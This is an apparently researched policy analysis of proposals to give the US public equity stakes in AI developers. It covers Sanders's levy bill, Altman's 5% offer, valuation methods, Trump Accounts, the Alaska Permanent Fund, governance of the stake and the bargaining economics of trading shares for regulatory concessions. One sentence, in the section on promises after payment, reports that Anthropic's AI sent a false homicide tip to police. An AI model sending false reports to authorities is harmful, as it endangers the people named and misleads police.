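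If a company owed a fixed percentage of its shares, swings in the share price would not change the number it had to hand over. They could change that number a great deal if the company owed a fixed sum in dollars and paid in shares, so the contract would need a rule for setting the price, such as an average over several months.

### The bill's rule for untraded shares

Sanders's levy is a fraction of a company's shares, so the Treasury can collect it without knowing what the company is worth. The Treasury needs a valuation only for the yearly payout, which is 5% of the average of the fund's month-end values. The U.S. Senate text values listed shares at their market price. For other shares, the Treasury may use the most recent transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and must revalue them at least once a year.

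The choice of valuation method could change the payout by billions of dollars. At November's valuation, half of OpenAI is worth $625 billion and would add about $31 billion to the year's payout. At March's valuation, it would add about $21 billion. If the Treasury revalued OpenAI only each spring, it would still be using the March figure.

Using the last transaction price would also repeat the error in the example above, where the headline figure was 25% higher than the true value. A good appraisal would correct for this, but it would also give officials discretion over a number that determines how much the fund can distribute. An administration facing an election would have a reason to prefer a high one.

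### AI inside a larger company

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI. Google's parent company Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, so 5% of either would mainly be a stake in an advertising business.

Suppose a conglomerate is worth $3 trillion, including an AI unit worth $300 billion. Contributing 5% of the conglomerate's equity would cost its owners $150 billion, half the value of the AI unit. The same contribution from a standalone AI company worth $300 billion would cost its owners only $15 billion. If every leading developer contributed 5% of its equity, as Altman reportedly proposed, conglomerates would give up far more per dollar of AI business than standalone companies would. The conglomerates would have good reason to refuse or to offer a stake in the AI unit alone.

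Valuing the unit requires internal prices, the amounts that one part of a company charges another. Suppose the unit takes in $10 billion from outside customers and spends $15 billion, and the group's search engine also uses the unit's models. The group's total profit is the same whatever the unit charges the search engine, but the unit's own profit is not. If it charges $2 billion, it loses $3 billion. If it charges $12 billion, it makes a profit of $7 billion and, at 20 times profit, is worth $140 billion.

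A tracking share is a share in the parent company whose dividends depend on the results of one division. It would let a conglomerate give the public an interest in its AI unit without breaking itself up. But the parent's managers would still set the prices its divisions charge each other, and the holder would normally have no separate claim on the unit's assets.

Sanders's bill requires structural separation instead. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, would make each covered company complete a split within 90 days of the bill becoming law, or of later coming within its scope. After the split, the company could not:

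- run any business outside the bill's AI categories
- own shares in another kind of business, or finance one
- have an owner engaged in another kind of business
- share directors or officers with a company the bill does not cover, or enter a joint venture with one

The rule on owners may apply well beyond Alphabet and Meta. Read literally, it would stop Amazon, and perhaps SoftBank and ordinary investment funds, from owning shares in OpenAI. If they all had to sell within the same 90 days, the share price could fall sharply just as the public received its half.

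Separation also means that contracts between two companies would set prices that used to be internal. A conglomerate's shareholders would keep all of the non-AI company but only half of the AI company, so they would save 50 cents on every dollar of value that a contract shifted to the non-AI company. They would want the AI company to supply models to the search engine at a low price for many years. The separation provision has no rule on the terms of such contracts, and 90 days is very little time for a regulator to examine them. The tax is also due at the deadline even if the split is incomplete, in which case the company that is supposed to pay it might not exist yet.

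### How much value the developers keep

Most of the value of a frontier developer comes from profits that it may or may not earn many years from now. Peterson worked backwards from the valuations to the revenue they would require, using a standard formula:

P = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / ((r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰)

P is the value of the company, and the sum runs over years 1 to 10. Rₜ is revenue in year t, and mₜ is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. The margin starts at −10% and rises steadily. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors require. Peterson sets g, the growth rate after year 10, at 2%.

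With a 15% discount rate and a final margin of 25%, OpenAI's $852 billion valuation requires revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, up from an annualized $24 billion in March 2026. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, it requires $347 billion. In the first case, about three-quarters of the value comes from after year ten. Using November's valuation of $1.25 trillion and current annualized revenue of $50 billion, the same formula gives required year-ten revenue of about $1.9 trillion in the first case and $500 billion in the second.

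The formula also shows how uncertain the stake's value is. If OpenAI's revenue grows steadily to $500 billion, the easier assumptions make the company worth $1.25 trillion and a 5% stake worth $62.5 billion. Under the harder assumptions, the same revenue makes the company worth about $345 billion and the stake about $17 billion.

The margin depends on how much of AI's benefit the developers can keep for themselves, and the evidence on this is mixed at best. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which took about 16% of those sales in fees. On the platform of the cloud company Vercel, the amount of text OpenAI's models processed nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but its value at published prices rose only about 15%. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based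 on the work, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain will go to the businesses and consumers who use it, and a fund with stakes only in developers will receive little. The fund would earn the most if a few developers could keep their prices high. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would partly avoid this problem by also holding stakes in companies that adopt AI.

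Sanders's fund would not share in the value that goes to businesses using AI models, and the bill's separation rule could make this problem worse. Peterson suggests that developers may try to keep more of that value by owning parts of those businesses, as OpenAI does with its stake in Thrive Holdings. The rule would make a covered company give up such stakes unless the other business was also in one of the bill's AI categories.

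### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful about these future profits in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but had to accept $1.25 trillion. That reduced the value of a 5% stake by $7.5 billion before any shares had changed hands. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1,261 points. KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year* reports that investors continued to pull money out of AI shares.

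Another fall followed on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that this was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5%, and the computing provider CoreWeave fell 12.2%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, partly because it had delayed a quarterly report. Anthropic's rise on the same day suggests that some investors expected customers to switch developers rather than stop buying AI. A fund with shares in every developer would be partly protected against such a switch, unlike a fund with only OpenAI's 5%.

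OpenAI's official valuation did not change that day, because its shares have no public market. If the November investors were counting on the revenue target of about $62 billion, they paid about 20 times revenue. At 20 times the actual $50 billion, OpenAI would be worth about $1 trillion and the 5% stake about $50 billion. The company plans to list in 2027, and until it does or raises more money, $1.25 trillion will remain its most recent transaction price.

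## Who would hold the stake, vote it and receive the income

Two members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about where any AI shares should go. On 17 June 2026, Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which would make individual children the owners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred that the government keep them in a type of sovereign wealth fund. Nobody had made a decision. Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake* reported that Altman had imagined a mix of Trump Accounts and the Alaska Permanent Fund.

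The administration had already dropped a broader plan for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025 because of worries about the national debt. That objection is weaker here, since a government that is given shares does not have to borrow to buy them.

### Trump Accounts

A Trump Account is a tax-deferred investment account that belongs to a child. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* describes the basic rules. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, and the government will add $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028 if their parents ask for it. Nobody can normally withdraw money before the child turns 18. Most withdrawals between then and age 59½ carry an extra 10% tax, with exceptions for costs such as higher education and a first home.

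A child born in 2026 could therefore not spend any money from donated AI shares until 2044. An adult who lost a job to AI would get nothing unless Congress opened the accounts to adults, as Anthropic has proposed.

The law also requires the accounts to invest only in funds that track a broad index of mainly American companies and charge no more than 0.10% a year, until the end of the year in which the child turns 17. The Treasury's proposed rules in the Federal Register repeat the law's ban on indexes that cover a single industry or sector, so a fund of AI companies would not qualify.

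Gifts of individual shares do not fit easily with these limits. In May 2026, InvestmentNews' *As Trump Accounts near blastoff, questions around implementation continue to swirl* (2026) reported that allowing them would require a change in the law. The Treasury went ahead without one. Its press release of 2 July, *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026), limits the gifts to "readily tradable public company stock". Under temporary regulations issued in September, families cannot refuse donated shares and generally cannot sell them for five years, or until the end of the year the child turns 17 if that comes first, according to *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026). The Treasury argues that the index-fund rule does not apply because the account spends none of its own money on the shares, but a court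 might disagree.

OpenAI cannot use this route now because its shares are not publicly traded. It could wait for its planned listing in 2027, or sell shares privately and have a charity or government body pass the cash on to the accounts. The IRS, the federal tax agency, exempts general contributions of this kind from the accounts' $5,000 annual limit. But the cash would have to go into index funds, so the children would own a little of the whole stock market and hardly any of OpenAI. If the government took the shares now, it would need something like Lutnick's fund to hold them until the listing. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November, so they should pass the Treasury's test.

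SpaceX, which merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has come closest to an actual transfer. On 25 November, SpaceX (2026) promised one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account, subject to government and other approvals, and said Musk would match the gift. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, notes that the company's half dilutes its other investors and that Musk cannot transfer his half until June 2027.

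At October's price of about $146, one share for each of the country's 72 million children would cost $10.5 billion. The promise may cover far fewer children, since just over six million families had signed up by July. *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026) reports that automatic enrolment could add 60 million children. However, their accounts may have become active too late to count. The size of SpaceX's gift depends on the number of accounts and not on a percentage of the company, so it is not a fixed contribution.

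### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, and oil companies pay the state royalties. In 1976 Alaskans voted to amend their constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income goes into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. A state corporation invests the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies. By 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

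Alaska therefore turns income from one industry into a stake in many others. Altman's proposed fund would start with shares in AI developers and would keep depending on AI unless it sold them. Alaska would be in a similar position if it had taken and kept shares in the oil companies.

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund to nearly every resident since 1982. The formula in state law takes 21% of the fund's realised income over the previous five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. The state followed this formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend after oil revenue collapsed. The next year the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not guarantee payment unless the legislature appropriated the money.

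A 2018 law set the total yearly withdrawal at about 5% of the fund's average value over five years. It now pays for both dividends and public services such as schools, so legislators decide every year how to split it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend. He then made deep cuts to public services, and opponents began a campaign to recall him. The dividend still changes sharply from year to year. It fell by 60% between 2022 and 2023, to $1,312, according to figures in the U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill.

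Sanders's fund could easily lead to the same kind of fight. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, but no money can be spent until Congress does so. Congress could use the money for direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. The $1,000-a-person payment that Sanders's office describes would use up the entire 5%, leaving nothing for the other purposes.

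### Households or the state

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares these schemes by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces their income. A basic income gives people money but no ownership. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf. Giving people their own shares lets them vote and collect dividends directly.

The Alaskan case seems to favour household ownership, because a governor cannot veto a dividend that a company pays directly to its shareholders. But Trammell and Ho also give reasons for the state to hold capital. People may save too little or invest badly, and some investments are open only to large investors, as OpenAI mostly is today. A five-year ban on sales stops families from selling too early, but also forces them to keep shares they may not want. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian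 think tank, objected to the Treasury's rules for this reason.

Another drawback of household ownership is that a single distribution of shares helps only the people eligible that year. This matters more over time, because children born later would get nothing unless the companies gave again, whereas a permanent fund could pay them too. A state fund can also pay for services instead of distributing cash, as Norway's does.

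Neither form of ownership would replace taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which households, the state or foreigners can own the automated capital. In the model, a state that promised everyone an income stayed solvent if it taxed enough, whoever owned the capital. In the model's standard runs, the excess profit of AI's owners was about an eighth of national output. At that level, a 5% stake would entitle the public to only about 0.6% of output.

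### Voting or passive shares

A public fund could take non-voting shares, or take ordinary shares and agree not to vote them. Existing owners would accept this more readily, and it would limit the government's conflict of interest as both part-owner and regulator of the company. But the fund could not then vote against managers who never paid a dividend or who created a new class of shares with a better claim on the profits. A compromise would be for the fund to vote only on changes that could reduce the value of its stake.

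No report specifies whether OpenAI's 5% would carry votes. Any votes would rarely decide anything, since OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board. Votes from shares in Trump Accounts might matter even less. SpaceX has promised Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk and other executives also own Class B shares with greater voting power, according to Semafor's *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*. If 72 million children received one share each, they would together own about 1% as many shares as Musk and have an even smaller fraction of his votes. Where the accounts hold index funds, the fund managers normally cast the votes.

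Sanders's bill would give half the votes in every covered company to a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation.

| Seat | Who supplies the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labour representative | Senate majority leader |
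| Expert in managing public or institutional funds | Speaker of the House |
| AI expert | Senate majority leader |
| Privacy and data protection expert | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security representative | Senate majority leader |

No more than four members could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in covered companies, have worked for one in the previous two years or join one in the five years after leaving.

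These rules would protect the commission fairly well from the companies, but less well from politicians. The bill does not say how many names a list must contain, so a congressional leader could submit just one and effectively make the choice. It also does not stagger the first terms, so most of the seats could become vacant at about the same time. Recruiting might also be hard, because the federal pay scale would limit the executive director's pay to less than $200,000 a year for running a $7 trillion fund.

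The commission would place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to win a vote. The representatives would have a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and "financial solvency". Solvency means only that a company can pay its debts, which is much less than private shareholders usually want. Other shareholders could not sue the representatives for pursuing these goals.

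The bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that has the effect of coordinating competitors. This may conflict with Sanders's wish to use the votes to slow AI down. If the commission voted to delay the next models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, each company could argue that the votes coordinated competitors. If the commission could therefore slow only one of them, doing so would help the other.

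The commission would have to publish all its votes at least quarterly, along with a yearly report on the main actions of commissioners who sit on company boards. But another clause bars commissioners from those boards, so on a literal reading the report would be empty. The drafters presumably meant the commission's representatives.

### What each person would receive

The table applies the bill's 5% yearly payout to several possible funds and divides the money among 340 million people, before administrative costs. OpenAI's current value is its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's is based on its share price on 4 December. According to Quartz, Altman's plan would also include Google and Meta. The $12 trillion in the fourth row is an assumed round figure for all the leading developers, including their parent companies, not a market estimate.

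| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic at current values | $177 billion | $8.8 billion | $26 |
| 5% of all leading developers, if worth $12 trillion | $600 billion | $30 billion | $88 |
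| Sanders's 50% levy | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

With a 5% stake, each additional $1 trillion of company value adds about $7 a year per person. For the annual payment to reach $1,000, the companies would have to be worth about $136 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A small stake could make the public feel like part-owners, as Trump hoped, but the income would be far too small to replace anyone's wages.

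Giving the shares only to children would make each gift look larger. A 5% stake in OpenAI, divided among 72 million children, would give each a one-time gift of about $870.

Even the small payouts in the table depend on the fund having enough cash. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time". Without dividends, a fund like Altman's would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year to make the payments. Under Sanders's bill, a payout cannot force the fund to sell shares, so his fund might pay nothing unless the commission chose to sell.

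### Paying now or building the fund

If a fund earns a yearly return r and pays out a share p of its value, then after t years its starting value V has become

V(1 + r − p)ᵗ.

Assuming a 7% return and a constant population, the $177 billion fund would grow by 2% a year if it paid out 5% a year from the beginning, and the annual payment would rise from $26 a person to about $39 after 20 years. If the fund paid nothing for 20 years, it could then pay about $100 a person each year. By then, however, each person would have missed about $630 in payments, and the higher payments would take almost another ten years to make up for that. Older people would mostly lose from waiting, and so would anyone who lost a job to AI in the next few years.

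Early payments can also help a fund survive. Jay Hammond, Alaska's governor when the state's fund began, wanted dividends partly so that residents would defend the fund against politicians looking for money to spend. This has protected the principal quite well, but many residents also press for larger dividends.

A fund that owns only AI shares would be an unreliable source of yearly income. If Sanders's fund were worth $7 trillion for four years and then $4.2 trillion throughout the fifth, the payment would fall from $1,030 a person to about $620, because the bill averages values over a single year. An average over all five years, similar to Alaska's, would keep the payment at about $950, but payments would then total 7.7% of the fund's remaining value. Because the bill rules out forced sales, the money would have to come from high dividends or from shares the commission chose to sell.

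Accepting some of this risk may be reasonable. If AI takes over much of people's work and its developers keep the profits, the developers' shares should rise as wages fall, so the fund would pay the most when people needed it most. This protection fails if AI replaces workers but competition drives its price down, because people would lose wages while the fund's shares lost value.

The fund could reduce its dependence on AI by selling 5% of its remaining AI shares each year and investing the proceeds in a broad index fund. After ten years it would have sold about 40% of them. This would be harder for Sanders's commission, because every share it sold would reduce its voting power.

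## What companies would get in return, and when the exchange pays

Altman's 5% offer would cost OpenAI's owners $62.5 billion in shares, and no agreed concession in return has been reported. Judging by what the industry already wanted from Washington, a developer might hope for preemption of state AI laws, faster release of new models, permission to export, official acceptance of self-regulation and protection from a harsher levy.

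### Preemption of state laws

The White House wanted preemption months before OpenAI's 5% offer became public. On 20 March 2026 it announced a framework for national legislation that covered preemption and liability protections, according to the law firm Proskauer.

In June the White House began bargaining with Congress over the details. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the White House would support laws on child safety and deepfakes if Congress overrode some state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the talks, wanted the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, urged the administration to abandon the talks. It pointed out that states would lose power only over the topics in the package, and warned that the administration might have to keep conceding more as child-safety groups pushed to add another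 bill.

The talks soon ran into trouble. On 24 June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the House and Senate were far apart, that child-safety groups disliked overriding state laws, and that White House officials disagreed about how far preemption should go.

By September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws but require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Developers would therefore get preemption along with stricter federal rules.

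None of these reports ties preemption to a contribution of equity, and equity seems unlikely to help companies get it. The administration, which would receive the shares, already wants preemption but cannot grant it. Congress could grant it, but its members have been asking for child safety rules and model testing.

### Faster release and export permission

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

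The order does not authorise compulsory licensing and creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that paid for a quicker review could not use the order to insist on one. The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that companies may feel obliged to take part because staying out could bring national security scrutiny and harm their reputations. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Tom's Hardware adds that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval.

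Avoiding an ordinary delay is probably not worth 5% of OpenAI. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to the company's revenue. A 30-day delay would then cost about $820 million in revenue, and the losses would reach $62.5 billion, the value of the 5% stake, only after about 76 such delays. The cost would be much higher if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there, or if the government blocked the model indefinitely.

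Anthropic briefly faced the second problem when its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable worldwide for most of June under the first US export controls on an AI model. Access returned on 1 July. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Anthropic offered shares to get the controls lifted. Nvidia and AMD, by contrast, openly agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences.

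Axios comes closest to linking the 5% stake with model releases, observing that a government holding the shares would have a vested interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The stake might create this incentive, but no source describes it as a term of the offer.

### Recognised self-regulation

In June, Trump said he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public". His meeting with the industry's leaders at the White House on 29 September produced an accord on self-regulation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results.

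Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests it is not legally binding. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found its scope and enforcement unclear on the day of the announcement. The text allows the steps to be made law later.

The accord has no reported link to an equity contribution. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs, to ease opposition to data centres. This is a kind of payment for public acceptance, but nobody gave a percentage or mentioned a national fund. In July, Axios had speculated that an international standards forum proposed by Altman might let the government invest while regulating more lightly.

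The developers obtained a form of recognised self-regulation without giving up any shares. This left them better off without a deal and gave them less reason to give up shares or profits for the same thing later.

### Protection from a harsher levy

Sanders wants ten times the percentage that Altman offered. Comparing the two plans, The Next Web observes that a donation would present OpenAI as "a willing participant, not a target". A public fund that already held AI shares might satisfy some voters who would otherwise support a levy.

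It might also have the opposite effect. A developer that gives the public 5% has accepted that the public should own part of it, and people could then argue about whether 5% is enough. Nobody with the power to stop a levy has publicly promised to do so in return for shares.

### When the owners gain

Let V₀ be the company's value without the concession and V₁ its value with it. If the company gives away a fraction s of its equity, its existing owners keep (1 − s)V₁. They gain if

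(1 − s)V₁ > V₀.

The concession must therefore raise the company's value by more than s / (1 − s), where s is the fraction of equity the company gives up. For a 1% stake, the threshold is 1.01%. For a 5% stake, it is 5.26%, or about $65.8 billion for OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. For a 50% stake, the concession would have to double the company's value.

Lower compliance costs alone are unlikely to be worth that much. At a discount rate of 10%, OpenAI would need to save about $6.6 billion a year forever to break even, or 13% of its current annual revenue. Preemption could be worth that much only if state laws might otherwise keep important products off the market or expose the company to enormous lawsuits.

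This calculation assumes that the concession is certain to follow the payment, that it lasts, and that the company could not get it for free. To relax these assumptions, let p be the chance of getting and keeping the concession with a payment, and a the chance of getting and keeping it without one. Let g be the proportion by which it would raise the company's value. The owners expect (1 − s)(1 + pg)V₀ if the company pays and (1 + ag)V₀ if it does not. They gain from paying if

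g > s / (p(1 − s) − a),

provided that p(1 − s) is larger than a. Otherwise paying never makes sense.

| Chance of the concession with a 5% payment | Chance without a payment | Rise in value needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | Payment never worthwhile |

A payment to the White House for preemption probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because the White House was already seeking preemption and Congress had other demands. A payment for permission to release one blocked model could be nearer the top, because officials could grant permission quickly and might well refuse it without the payment.

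The formula also leaves out any direct effect of the stake on the company's value. Investors might pay more for a company that seemed to have official backing, or less for one in which politicians had votes. If every developer received the same concession, competition might lead them to pass much of the saving on to customers, and V₁ would rise by less than the saving.

The calculation is different for a gift meant to prevent a levy. Suppose the owners face a chance q of a levy that takes half the company. Without a gift, they can expect to keep 1 − 0.5q of its value. If a 5% gift removed the risk completely, they would keep 0.95, so the gift pays when q is above 10%. If the possible levy were 20%, q would have to be above 25%.

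A gift is unlikely to remove all the risk of a levy, because a later Congress could still pass one. If any levy would come on top of the gift, a company facing a 20% risk comes out ahead only if the gift cuts that risk to below about 10.5%. If the gift cuts the risk by only a quarter, the company comes out ahead only if the risk starts above about 35%.

The chance of Sanders's exact bill becoming law under Trump seems well below 10%. But owners have to plan beyond one presidency, and large job losses could change the politics quickly. Owners may also be willing to pay more than these formulas allow to avoid a very bad outcome, as people do when they buy insurance.

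### When the public gains

The public receives a stake worth sV₁. Let H be the harm it can expect from the weaker rules, after subtracting benefits such as cheaper products or earlier access to them. The public gains if sV₁ is greater than H. Both sides can gain only if the percentage lies in this range:

H / V₁ < s < 1 − V₀ / V₁

Such a percentage exists only if the concession is worth more to the company (V₁ − V₀) than it costs the public (H).

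If a concession raised OpenAI's value by 10%, from $1.25 trillion to $1.375 trillion, the owners would give as much as 9.1% of the company for it. If the expected harm to the public were $40 billion, the public should accept any stake above 2.9%. A 5% stake, worth about $69 billion, would suit both sides, but no stake would if the expected harm were more than $125 billion.

Whether a deal is worth making depends almost entirely on H, the expected harm from the concession, which nobody can measure well. If a concession raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.4 percentage points, the expected harm would be $40 billion. If it raised the chance by 1.25 points, the expected harm would be $125 billion, and no deal would be worth making. Experts could easily disagree by more than the difference between those two estimates.

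The harm may also fall on people who get nothing from the fund. Suppose the same concession causes another $120 billion of expected harm in other countries. The American government and OpenAI would both still gain from a 5% stake, but the total harm of $160 billion would exceed the $125 billion gain in the company's value. If the shares went into Trump Accounts, many American adults would also get nothing from the fund.

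The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain because either the promised success is hype or 5% is "not nearly enough to cover the damage". The first point is right, since shares in a disappointing company would be worth little. The second is less convincing as an objection to an exchange. If AI would eliminate the same jobs with or without the concession, the deal does not cause those losses, and the government could still tax the companies to pay for them.

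Sometimes H will be negative because the rule does more harm than good. The government should then drop the rule without asking for shares. If officials expected payment for removing bad rules, they would have a reason to keep them until somebody paid.

### Companies that refuse to pay

A holdout is a company that refuses to contribute but still benefits from the concessions the others paid for. Preemption is especially vulnerable to holdouts because an ordinary preemption law would cover every developer.

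Suppose five equally valuable developers are each asked to give 5% of their equity in exchange for a concession that would raise each company's value by 10%. If all five contribute and Congress passes the law, each company's owners end up with 0.95 × 1.10, or 104.5% of what they had. If four contributions are enough to get the law passed, the fifth company can refuse and its owners end up with 110%. Every company would prefer to be the one that refuses, so the deal may collapse even though all five would gain from it.

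Under Altman's plan, every leading US developer would contribute the same percentage, which deals with part of this problem, but there was no known way to make them agree. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign by July that they would take part.

On 18 October, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base. The plan still needed stockholder approval, and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The contribution is nominally fixed, but it would not go to a public fund. Anthropic may be harder to persuade to give Washington another 5% now that it has promised 5% to its own fund.

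The government could limit the concession to companies that contribute. That would be fairly easy with faster reviews, and Congress could in principle write a preemption law that protected only contributors. But two equally risky models would then face different rules because one developer had handed over shares. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, made a related complaint about OpenAI's offer, telling Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval" and hurt competition.

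Another solution is an agreement that takes effect only if every company joins, as in Bova and colleagues' version of the Windfall Clause, but the last company to sign could then demand better terms. Congress could also prevent holdouts by making the contribution compulsory, but the government would then no longer need to offer the companies anything in return.

### Promises after payment

Even if every company paid, each side could stop honoring the deal once it had what it wanted. The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem in the early 1970s, mainly in mining and oil. A government offers a foreign company generous terms to attract it. Once the company has built the mine and cannot move it, the government has less reason to keep those terms and may raise taxes. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

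A transfer of shares has a similar weakness. Once the government owns 5% of a developer, a new president or Congress could bring back strict rules and keep the stake. How far a contract could prevent this is a legal question, but a concession that takes an act of Congress to reverse is safer than one an official can withdraw the next day.

The September accord shows how little an informal understanding can settle. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that within weeks of the accord, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for AI companies. The demand seems reasonable, but a company that had paid 5% in exchange for voluntary oversight might have felt cheated.

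Companies can break their side of the deal too. After getting a lighter rule, a developer might issue new shares that dilute the public's stake, put off dividends for years or abandon safety commitments that helped win support for the deal.

Vernon's pattern may not fit AI perfectly. A mine is most valuable to the government once it exists, but a government that wants access to the best AI will also need next year's model, which the developer hasn't built yet. The developer therefore keeps some bargaining power after it has paid.

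Paying in instalments would reduce the company's risk. It could transfer 1% a year for five years, with each transfer due only if the concession still applied. If the government withdrew the concession after two years, the company would have given up only 2%. The disadvantage for the public is that the government would lose the remaining transfers if it tightened the rule, even after learning that the rule was dangerously weak.

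### Why the companies made their offers

Altman's explanation, according to The Decoder, is that a financial stake is the best way to share AI profits with the public. His much larger 2021 plan gives this explanation some support, since it came long before any federal review had delayed an OpenAI model.

Others see the offer as a way to gain protection. Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund may simply shield AI companies from regulation and competition, including from China. Similarly, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that companies expect to gain more from favourable policies than they lose in stock. This matches the owners' condition in the model. They wrote before the 5% offer became public, so this is a judgement about what companies generally want,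 not evidence of a particular deal.

The protection might also be financial. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby describes the stake as a signal to investors that the government is on Sam Altman's side and will help OpenAI win contracts, which would make its stock market listing more attractive. He believes this partly because he thinks OpenAI is in financial trouble. The conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz fears that AI companies will come to depend on loan guarantees and other government support.

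Intel's share price is some evidence for Mallaby's view. By July it had risen nearly 400% since the government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025, though Axios points out that chip shares in general had done well. OpenAI's fundraising is harder to interpret. In November it raised money at a higher valuation than in March without a government stake, but it got less than it had hoped.

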